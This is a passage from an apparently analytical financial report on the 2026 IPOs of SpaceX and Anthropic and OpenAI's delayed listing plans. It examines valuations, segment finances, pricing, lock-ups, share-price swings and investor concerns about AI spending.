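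Investors still bought other kinds of companies. SOLV Energy, which builds power plants and benefits from demand for AI data centers, gained 29.4% in the week that Clear Street postponed its IPO, according to Smith. Matt Witheiler, who invests in late-stage private companies at Wellington Management, told the *Journal* that the largest listings would attract "incredible demand" while some software companies would be "worth zero". He was more hopeful about smaller technology companies in general, because funds for small and medium-sized companies cannot buy the giants and still need new shares to buy.

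## SpaceX: the June offering and its aftermath

SpaceX went public four months after the selloff, in the largest IPO in history. Demand was as strong as investors had predicted in February, but the stock fell below its offer price within five weeks and was slightly below that price again in early December. The fear that AI would replace software did SpaceX little harm, but its shares fell when investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, because by then SpaceX was spending heavily on AI.

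### Expectations in February

In late February SpaceX was aiming to list in June or July at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to the *Journal* article that Low reproduces. IFR reported that Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, was considering June because of his birthday and an alignment of the planets. PitchBook (2026) put the planned sale at $50 billion to $75 billion. It estimated that this sum, plus $50 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, would roughly equal the total US venture-backed companies had raised in IPOs over the previous decade.

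Bankers had good reasons to think the selloff would not stop such a deal. Claude plug-ins could not replace a satellite launch business, and some of the money leaving software was going into companies that benefit from AI. Zach Ullman, a partner at the investment firm Lead Edge Capital, told Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) that even Rolls-Royce was doing well because it makes engines for data centers. IFR argued that very large listings make investors afraid of missing out. Fund managers have a particular reason for this fear because their clients compare them with an index, and a company worth over $1 trillion would soon be one of its largest members.

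The rest of the IPO market started the year slowly. By April, Fortune (2026) was putting SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic in a category of their own.

### Rockets, satellites and AI

SpaceX became partly an AI company during the selloff. It acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer, on February 2, the day before the heaviest selling of software shares. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). xAI makes the Grok chatbot and had bought the social network X in March 2025.

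Musk controlled all three companies, so the accounts combine them as one business for the whole of 2025. The profit and spending figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on June 3. The revenue figures for Connectivity come from Quartz (2026), those for Space from Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), and those for AI from Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO* (2026).

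| 2025, rounded | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (Starlink satellite internet) | $11.4bn | $4.4bn | $7.2bn | $4.2bn |
| Space (rocket launches) | $4.0bn | −$0.7bn | $0.7bn | $3.8bn |
| AI (Grok, X and data centers) | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn | −$1.2bn | $12.7bn |
| Whole company | $18.7bn | −$2.6bn | $6.6bn | $20.7bn |

Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The Space segment lost money partly because SpaceX chose to spend $3 billion developing Starship, its next rocket. The AI losses were harder to defend. Broadband Breakfast reported that some SpaceX investors called the xAI and X deals bailouts.

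The AI business became more expensive in 2026. In the first quarter it lost $2.5 billion and accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending. Starlink's subscribers had doubled in a year to 10.3 million, but the average subscriber paid $66 a month, down from $86.

In May, Anthropic, whose plug-ins had made the February selloff much steeper, agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX's data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. SpaceX would therefore benefit if more businesses used Claude, the trend that had frightened software investors. However, either company can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

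In its prospectus, SpaceX also estimated the market for enterprise applications at $22.7 trillion, most of the $28 trillion in total sales it hoped to compete for. Investors had been selling shares of the established suppliers in that market since January.

### One price instead of a range

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 new shares at an expected price of $135 each, with no price range. When the price is fixed in advance, investors say only how many shares they want. If they ask for more than are available, the banks ration the shares instead of raising the price.

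SpaceX had done some of the usual price-finding in meetings with investors before the road show, according to SiliconANGLE. It may have lowered its target valuation as a result. In May, people familiar with the deal were talking about a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion.

A company that sets a fixed price and keeps to it avoids the bad signal that Clear Street sent with its cut, and individual investors know exactly what they will pay. But the company cannot easily raise the price if demand is strong. If the market falls before the sale, it must either make an obvious cut or keep a price that now looks high.

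The Nasdaq 100 index lost about 5% on Friday, June 5, two days after SpaceX announced its price (Duprey, 2026, *Will SpaceX’s $1.75 Trillion IPO Valuation Survive Friday's Market Rout?*). SpaceX kept its terms. It had enough orders to take the risk, with investors asking for nearly four times the shares on offer, or almost $300 billion of stock (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX IPO*). The company confirmed the $135 price on June 11 (SpaceX, 2026, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*).

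Individuals usually get few shares in an IPO, but SpaceX wanted them as buyers. It arranged for brokers including Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood to sell them shares at the price institutions paid. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) also offered individuals in Europe up to 55.6 million shares, a tenth of the deal. CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading* cites a Bloomberg report that individuals ordered more than $100 billion of stock. PitchBook (2026) estimated that they received roughly 30% of the offering, or about $22 billion, which is less than a quarter of what they ordered. Some had probably ordered more than they wanted because they expected rationing.

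The banks charged SpaceX $0.90 a share, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, or about 0.7% of the price. Their fees totaled about $500 million. By comparison, Liftoff had expected fees and costs to take more than 5% of its February proceeds.

Buyers in the IPO got almost no say in how Musk runs SpaceX. He holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and had 82.4% of the votes after the offering. The shares sold in the IPO made up 4.2% of the company but carried less than 1% of the votes. SpaceX's bylaws also require shareholders to own a combined 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf.

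The $1.77 trillion valuation includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk may never fully own. To keep 1 billion of them, he has to raise SpaceX's market value to set levels and establish a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on similar market-value targets and on building very large data centers away from Earth. Without these shares, SpaceX was worth $1.59 trillion at the offer price. Its fully diluted value, which includes them along with employees' options and stock awards, was about $1.85 trillion.

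### The first day

The shares opened at $150 on June 12, climbed as high as $176.52 and closed at $160.95, up 19%. With a first-day gain of $25.95 a share on 555.6 million shares, SpaceX left $14.4 billion on the table, more than the $13.1 billion total for all the 2025 listings in Ritter's data. Ritter told CBS News that the opening price was disappointing compared with what betting markets had predicted. He also expected the gain, if it lasted, to be the largest in dollars of any IPO.

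The banks later bought all 83.3 million shares under their option, which raised the total to $86.2 billion and the money left on the table to $16.6 billion. With or without option shares, SpaceX raised nearly three times as much as Saudi Aramco did in its 2019 listing. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) called the deal more than double the size of Aramco's, but it compared SpaceX's $75 billion, which excludes option shares, with Aramco's $29.4 billion, which includes them.

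SpaceX probably could not have collected the whole $14.4 billion by charging more. Only about 5% of its stock was available to trade, even with the option shares, and many people wanted more shares than they had received in the offering. The stock also traded below $135 within weeks, which suggests that the offer price was not especially low.

### The share price since June

The high of $201.80 and the late-July price come from ION Analytics' *SpaceX’s share price woes dampen IPO outlook for 2H26* (2026). The later prices come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) and 金融界's *美股异动* (2026), a Chinese market report.

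| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from the $135 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, close | $160.95 | +19% |
| Highest price before late July | $201.80 | +49% |
| Week to July 17 | First fall below $135 | – |
| Late July | about $115 | almost −15% |
| About October 28 | $145.23 | +8% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | −6% |
| December 4, during trading | $131.29 | −3% |

On December 4 the stock was down more than 5%, so it must have closed above $138 the day before. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed at the company's annual meeting on December 3 that a special committee was studying a merger with SpaceX and that the companies had no agreement. 金融界 linked the fall to this news, but the link is uncertain because the meeting added little new information. Musk had already said in October that both companies had formed committees to negotiate.

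### A valuation with room to fall

The offer price valued SpaceX at about 95 times its 2025 revenue and about 270 times its adjusted EBITDA, before counting its debt. If Starlink's segment were worth 40 times its EBITDA, the multiple AppLovin had when Liftoff's road show began, it would account for $287 billion of the $1.77 trillion valuation. That would leave nearly $1.5 trillion for the rocket and AI businesses, both of which lost money in 2025.

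Morningstar analysts valued SpaceX at only $780 billion based on forecasts of its future cash flow, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). That is about $60 a share. Much of the difference depends on projects such as data centers in orbit, which may arrive late or not at all. PitchBook tracked 51 of SpaceX's past commitments and found that the company eventually met 66% of them, but only 17% on time, with an average delay of 2.2 years. For investors who require a return of 10% a year, cash that arrives 2.2 years late is worth about 19% less today than cash that arrives on time.

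Kennedy, of Renaissance Capital, accepted the case for a lower valuation but told CBS News that "some stocks are expensive and stay expensive." That is the main problem with using valuation to explain the fall. Investors could read about SpaceX's losses in May, yet they ordered almost four times the available shares in June. The high price meant the stock could fall a long way, but something else must have changed in July.

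### Shares coming to market

Expected sales by insiders are another possible cause. SpaceX staggered the release of its locked-up shares over more than a year, instead of freeing them all at once after the usual 180 days. The dates below are counted from June 11, and the figures are the most that holders could sell.

| Release | Shares |
|---|---|
| August 6, after second-quarter results | 912m |
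| August 20 | 319m |
| September 9 and 10 | 378m |
| September 24, October 9 and October 24 | 985m in total |
| After third-quarter results, reported in October | 1.3bn |
| December 8 | 798m |
| In stages, from early 2027 to summer 2027 | 1.8bn |
| June 12, 2027 (Musk's shares) | 6.4bn |

The first release of shares alone was larger than the IPO. Insiders also had profits to protect. In the spring SpaceX had bought back some Class A shares at an average of $105.32, and ION Analytics noted in late July that the company was still worth more than it had ever been while private. PitchBook argued that the supply of shares would matter more than earnings for the first 18 months. It expected index funds, which have to buy companies that join their index, to absorb only part of the new supply.

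The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The stock first fell below $135 in mid-July, weeks before anyone could sell locked-up shares. Investors may have sold early in anticipation of the August release, but the price then rose by about a quarter between late July and late October, while up to 2.6 billion shares, four times the number sold in the IPO, became free to trade. If supply had been the main problem, the price should have kept falling.

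The share release after the third-quarter results was the largest so far and may have hurt the stock more. The stock fell 12% in the 30 days to November 27, but AI shares also slumped in early November, so the effect of the release is hard to isolate. Another 798 million shares become free to trade on December 8, which will bring the tradable portion of the company to about 40%.

### Worry over AI spending

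The best explanation for the July fall is that investors were selling AI companies in general. Smith (2026) wrote that concern about "bottomless, circular spending" had pushed down AI infrastructure shares the week SpaceX first fell below its offer price. Spending is circular when AI companies are one another's customers and investors, so that one company's revenue depends on another's ability to keep raising money. SpaceX was exposed to this because Anthropic paid it rent for computing power, and those payments could stop if Anthropic ran short of cash or found cheaper computing power elsewhere.

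Other AI shares fell further that week. Cerebras, which designs AI chips, lost 19.6%, and CoreWeave lost 17.6%. SailPoint, Figma and Netskope, three software stocks that had fallen sharply in February, each gained more than 10%. Investors were partly reversing the February trade, moving money out of AI and back into software.

Cheap competition from China added to the worry. An investor told ION Analytics that some studies put open Chinese models only about four months behind the best American ones. If businesses choose those models, Grok will be harder to sell, and Anthropic may need less of SpaceX's computing power.

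SpaceX's shares have also risen with AI stocks. On November 27, when AI shares recovered after Thanksgiving, SpaceX gained 6%, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026). Factors other than AI also affected the shares. Firefly Aerospace, a rocket company without a large AI business, lost 20% in the same July week as Cerebras, and Smith also mentioned the Iran war and changing interest-rate policy. Investors seem to have been avoiding speculative companies more broadly, and SpaceX was one of the most expensive.

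### What the fall did to later deals

Bankers had treated SpaceX's IPO as a test for the AI listings planned after it. By late July, investors who had bought shares in the offering and kept them had lost more than $12 billion on paper. Some bankers told ION Analytics that this could weaken demand for Anthropic's IPO and for OpenAI's, which they no longer expected before 2027. One investor in SpaceX's offering said Anthropic was pressing ahead against a background that was "not great". One banker thought Anthropic would have learned from SpaceX's experience, but said investors had doubts they had not had a few months earlier.

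Two smaller companies linked to the AI boom struggled in the week that SpaceX first fell below $135. Csquare, a data center operator, priced its IPO below the expected range, and its shares then fell 2%. Standard Nuclear, which makes reactor fuel, cut its offering by more than half, and its shares fell 18%. The same selloff was hitting all three companies, so SpaceX's decline was probably not the main reason for either result. Csquare also had heavy debt, and investors had recently lost money on X-Energy, another nuclear company.

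The investor in the SpaceX offering expected companies with little connection to AI to benefit, such as the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's and the Danish drugmaker Leo Pharma. The bankers worried most about Anthropic while SpaceX's shares were still falling. By late October SpaceX was trading above its offer price again, and Anthropic went public in November.

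## Anthropic: the November offering

Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18, less than ten months after it released the plug-ins that made the February selloff much steeper. Although AI shares were slumping again, the company priced the offering above its marketed range and raised more than SpaceX had in June. The stock fell below its offer price on its fourth day of trading, then closed at a record high less than a week later.

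### A valuation that grew more slowly than revenue

Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion in early 2026. On May 28 the company announced it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Four days later it confidentially submitted a draft of its IPO filing, which it said gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note, Rolfes (2026) judged that the company had proved its quality but had not yet justified its price.

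Revenue explains much of the increase. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that first-half revenue was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. About $3.4 billion of the 2025 revenue therefore came in the second half of that year.

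The table compares each valuation with annualized revenue. It uses the fully diluted value for the IPO because valuations in private funding rounds are usually fully diluted too.

| | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate (calculated) | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $350bn | $7bn (second half of 2025) | 51 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $32bn (first half of 2026) | 30 |
| November 2026, offer price | about $1,490bn | $68bn (third quarter of 2026) | 22 |

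The valuation more than quadrupled, but investors paid less and less for each dollar of revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that talk of $2 trillion began in late summer and that some people were still floating that figure a few weeks before the road show. Applying May's multiple of 30 to third-quarter revenue gives almost exactly $2 trillion, so the optimists were in effect assuming that investors would keep paying that multiple.

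According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, talk of Anthropic's valuation dropped to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion before the company settled on a range of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Some of that movement may come from people counting shares differently. But Anthropic's accounts, published on October 26, had also shown slower growth in the third quarter, and AI shares had slumped in early November.

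### Growth, losses and computing contracts

Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, gives three reasons for the third-quarter slowdown: OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic ran short of computing power, and some companies switched to cheaper open models. The shortage is the least worrying for investors because Anthropic can win back lost sales once it has more capacity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

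The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude had risen from fewer than 100 to 1,900 in a year. But the top five customers provided 25% of revenue, so losing one of them would hurt the company. If that share held, the top five paid Anthropic more than $4 billion in the third quarter.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion spent on short-term computing power. Without that spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, but it would have had less capacity to sell, so investors cannot dismiss the cost as a one-time item. Over the longer term, computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, according to Damodaran.

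The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, mostly because of an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares, and as the shares rose in value, it had to record the increase in what it owed the noteholders as a loss. Damodaran puts this charge at $72 billion of the $80 billion first-half loss. The charge used no cash, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

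The computing contracts are a larger risk. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, and the amended filing a week later raised the figure to $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had between $114 billion and $131 billion on hand before the IPO, depending on what the total includes, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Together they would cover just over a quarter of the commitments. Anthropic has to pay the rest from future revenue or new fundraising. Damodaran puts its credit rating at BB+, just below investment grade.

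Some of the contracts appear in other companies' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces several besides the SpaceX deal. TeraWulf, a data center company, has leased Anthropic a site in Kentucky for 20 years. Another company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic's growth stalled, some of the losses would therefore fall on its suppliers.

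### One price, several market values

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10 but did not state a valuation. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put it at about $1.3 trillion, Nolan put it at up to $1.4 trillion, and other outlets' figures ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.45 trillion.

The differences come from the share count. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites the filing for 13.09 billion outstanding shares and another 2.85 billion that employees and others could receive through options and stock awards. Anthropic later added 155 million shares to the sale, bringing the outstanding total to about 13.2 billion. Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026) cites a market value from Dow Jones that implies the same number.

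The highest published values imply about 18 billion shares, 2 billion more than outstanding shares, options and awards combined. Anthropic may have reserved the extra shares for future awards or for other securities that convert into stock.

| Share price | 13.2bn outstanding shares | 16.0bn with options and awards | 18bn, as in the highest press figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92tn | $1.12tn | $1.26tn |
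| $78, top of the range | $1.03tn | $1.25tn | $1.40tn |
| $83, offer price | $1.10tn | $1.33tn | $1.49tn |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.47tn | $1.79tn | $2.01tn |
| About $121, December 3 close | $1.60tn | $1.94tn | $2.18tn |

Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gave $2 trillion. Both figures match the last column. Anthropic's valuation based on outstanding shares alone had not reached $2 trillion by early December.

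The choice of share count also affects the comparison with May. Subtracting the $105 billion of new money from the $1.49 trillion valuation leaves about $1.38 trillion, 44% above the $965 billion that investors accepted less than six months earlier. Based on outstanding shares, the existing business was worth only slightly more than in May, but the May figure probably used a different share count.

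### How Anthropic ran the sale

On November 9, at the start of the road show, an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a document listing about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, then emailed again to say the figures were wrong, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. The Information reported that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong papers. The filing published the next day offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would raise about 7% less money at the top of the range. Anyone who saw both versions might have taken the second for a cut and suspected weak demand, the same signal that hurt Clear Street.

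Demand was strong. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that on November 17 the banks were steering investors toward the top of the range or higher. The next day Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It had increased the number of shares by 19% and still priced them $5 above the top of the range. Existing holders supplied only 24 million of the shares. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic had marketed its shares with an ordinary price range, so the price could rise with demand.

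When the deal closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks had bought another 147 million shares under their option, bringing the public sale to $93.5 billion. SpaceX had raised $86.2 billion on the same basis. Anthropic's banks earned about $550 million, or 0.68% of the main offering, and charged nothing on the option shares.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought a combined $26 billion of stock privately at the offer price. Most of them make or design the chips that Anthropic's models run on, so part of their investment will probably return to them as sales. Such circular spending had worried investors in July. But the purchase guaranteed Anthropic a large sum whatever happened in the public sale, and these buyers, unlike BlackRock in Clear Street's offering, had signed agreements.

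Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the public shares for individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most $16.3 billion of shares in the main offering, compared with the estimated $22 billion that individuals received from SpaceX.

Public shareholders have little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but has no economic value. The seven co-founders hold it through a joint company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and must balance profit against the company's stated aim of developing AI responsibly. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

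The most unusual feature was that many of Anthropic's employees and investors had no lock-up and could sell from the first day. Ritter told Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, that this made the deal unique and that the extra supply might smooth early trading. The lack of a lock-up for these holders also avoided the large scheduled releases of stock that SpaceX faced. But buyers in the IPO had to compete with insiders who had paid far less and could take profits immediately.

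Ashley MacNeill, who spent 12 years taking technology companies public at Morgan Stanley, criticized the handling of the deal. Anthropic presents itself as a company that may one day cure cancer, she told a conference on December 7, "and yet it can't figure out how to price its IPO." *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she also argued that Anthropic's trading showed how poorly people understand the technical side of public markets. MacNeill now works at Vista Equity Partners, which owns software companies and so has reasons to dislike the enthusiasm for Anthropic. Her complaint about the price is hard to test because the stock traded both well above and well below $83 within two weeks.

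### The first day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the offer price, then slipped to close at $97.17, 17% above it. Phillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* that the S&P 500 lost 2.2% that day and that major US indexes were at seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI.

The gain of $14.17 a share can produce several figures for the money left on the table.

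| Shares counted | Number | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | 980m | $13.9bn |
| Main offering and option shares | 1,127m | $16.0bn |
| Public sale and private sale | 1,440m | $20.4bn |

Tully puts the money Anthropic left on the table at $14.3 billion for the main offering, slightly more than the share price and share count support, and about $20 billion in all, which he calls a record. It was not a record on the usual measure, because SpaceX left $14.4 billion in its main offering and $16.6 billion with the option shares included. Anthropic's total is higher only if the private sale is counted. The discount in that sale went to suppliers and partners that Anthropic had reasons to please, so it is less clearly a loss than a discount to strangers would be.

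The measure also depends heavily on the date used. Three sessions later the shares closed below $83, and at that price Anthropic had left no money on the table. At the December 3 close, the same 1,127 million public shares were worth $43 billion more than their buyers had paid.

### Eleven days of trading

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
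| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close (calculated) | about $89 | +7% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3, close (calculated) | about $121 | +46% |
| December 4, early high | $124.17 | +50% |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

The whole AI sector fell on November 20. *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) gives losses of 8.5% for Anthropic, about 14% for Nvidia and about 13% for AMD, and also mentions a reported US accounting investigation of Nvidia. Someone who bought Anthropic at the first trade lost a fifth of their money in two days.

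The next fall was more specific to Anthropic. AI shares rallied on Monday, November 23, but Anthropic's did not, and on Tuesday they dropped another 6.5%, touching $75.61 before recovering a little (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Sales by holders without a lock-up may have contributed, although the price alone is not enough to confirm this. One analyst called the drop "the real price discovery", while analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

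The rebound was even faster. The shares gained 15.9% on November 30 alone and closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They rose another 8.3% to a record close on December 3, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). AI shares in general had recovered after Thanksgiving, which explains some of the increase. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggested that buying by index funds could push the price higher. Traders who buy ahead of index funds often sell to them afterward, so some of this demand may be temporary.

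Trading was less smooth than Ritter had hoped. Over eleven sessions, the highest price was 68% above the lowest, even though insiders were free to sell.

### The case for and against $83

For buyers at the offer price to earn 10% a year for ten years, Anthropic's value would have to grow from $1.49 trillion to about $3.9 trillion. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times profit, a generous price for a mature company, that value would require a yearly profit of $155 billion. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $515 billion at a 30% profit margin, or about $1 trillion at 15%. From the third-quarter rate of $68 billion, revenue would have to grow by 22% a year in the first case and 31% in the second. Issuing more shares to pay for computing power would raise both required growth rates.

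Growth of 22% a year seems modest for a company that doubled its quarterly revenue within months. Anthropic's supporters could also point to the falling share of revenue spent on computing. The 30% margin is the weaker assumption, since Anthropic has not yet shown that it can earn that much while renting enough capacity to grow, and cheap open models put pressure on its prices. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. That would make even the next few years hard to forecast.

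Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects such exercises altogether. He argues that nobody can know what the AI industry will look like in five years, and jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation is probably whether one assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. That change matters less than he suggests, because at a required return of 10% it adds only 8% to the value of the later cash flows. But the calculation above supports his broader point, since halving the profit margin doubles the revenue Anthropic needs.

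Nizar Tarhuni, who leads research at PitchBook, gave the best explanation of why investors bought anyway. He told the December conference that it is hard to persuade people to rely on profits 12 to 14 years away, but that Anthropic is enormous and still growing like a young startup, so they can justify buying based on the cash it may earn in two or three years.

Past giant listings give buyers some reason for caution. Phillips found that shares in five of the six biggest technology IPOs from Facebook's onward were below their first-day close six months later. The sample is small, and the comparison has little relevance to investors who paid the offer price, though it has more for those who bought at $111.50.

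### Did money move from software to Anthropic?

Anthropic's valuation rose by about $600 billion between early 2026 and May. Private investors set that price, and many of them had probably never owned shares in the software companies that Claude threatened. Those shares had lost a trillion dollars in value by February 5 because their prices fell. Every seller had a buyer, so the selloff did not free up a trillion dollars for investors to move into Anthropic.

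Investors needed cash to buy into the IPO, and funds may have sold other shares to raise it. If they had mainly sold software, software stocks should have fallen more than others around November 19, but the whole market was down and the reported losses were heaviest among chipmakers. Investors do sometimes treat AI infrastructure and software as opposites. In July they had briefly moved from AI infrastructure back into software, but there is little sign that they treated the two as opposites when Anthropic listed.

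Customers' spending supports the story even less. Anthropic's revenue multiplied while Figma's grew by almost half. Much of what businesses spent on Claude was therefore in addition to what they already paid for software. That could change when contracts come up for renewal, which was the original fear in February.

Scarcity explains more. Until November, investors who wanted shares in a leading AI model developer had to buy SpaceX, which also makes rockets and satellites, or a large company such as Google, which has many other businesses. Jill Chase, a partner at Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG, said public investors had been "sort of guessing about the rest" of the industry beyond chips and data centers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Both have an interest in high AI valuations, but the 34% jump at the opening is consistent with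 what they said.

Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's shares were less scarce than SpaceX's. The public sale covered about 8% of the company, compared with 5% at SpaceX, and many insiders could sell immediately. The stock soon fell below $83, as expected if the added supply had ended a shortage, but then rose to $121 while those insiders could still sell. Index buying may explain some of the recovery. The rest suggests that investors wanted the growth itself and were unsure what to pay for it.

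In February, investors had marked down software companies with steady revenue because they could not predict how those companies would do beyond the next few years. Anthropic's long-term future was at least as uncertain, but its sales were growing so quickly that investors were willing to overlook this.

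## OpenAI: filed but not listed

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a confidential IPO filing one week after Anthropic submitted its own. Anthropic was trading by November, but OpenAI had still not published its filing in early December. OpenAI's advisers and investors worried about volatile share prices, the company's losses and its spending on computing power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave AI safety as the reason for the delay. The February fear that AI would replace software did not visibly contribute to it.

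### From late 2026 to 2027

*A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) cites a January report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter. The company had hired finance executives and begun informal talks with banks. It reportedly hoped to list before Anthropic and attract investors who wanted shares in a company devoted to AI. *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'* (The Manila Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report of a target valuation of up to $1 trillion and a possible debut in September. OpenAI announced neither a date nor a price.

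OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a statement of a few sentences, appeared on June 8. OpenAI wrote that it was announcing the filing because it expected a leak, and that it had not decided on timing. It said "it may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The other details in that week's headlines came from unnamed people. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to them, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on a listing as soon as the fall.

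Two days later The Information published parts of a message in which Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*. On June 25 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Advisers had told Altman that he could wait until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation or list sooner for less, and he had called a lower valuation a nonstarter, according to Quartz.

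| Date in 2026 | Expected timing | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Newspaper report |
| June 8 | Undecided | OpenAI's statement |
| June 8 | As soon as the fall | Unnamed people |
| June 10 | "Within the next year" | Leaked message from Altman to staff |
| June 25 | Leaning toward 2027 | Unnamed people |
| August 19 | 2027, if not sooner | Sarah Friar, finance chief, to staff |
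| September 11 | "Not 2026" | Altman, in an interview |
| November 4 | Ready in 2027 | Greg Brockman, president, at a conference |
| December 1 | First half of 2027 | Newspaper report |

The August entry comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), the September entry from Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026), the November entry from Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), and the December entry from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The plan has changed less since June than the headlines suggest. The one-year schedule Altman gave his staff in June runs until June 2027, so a listing in the first half of 2027 would still meet it.

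### What the filing commits OpenAI to

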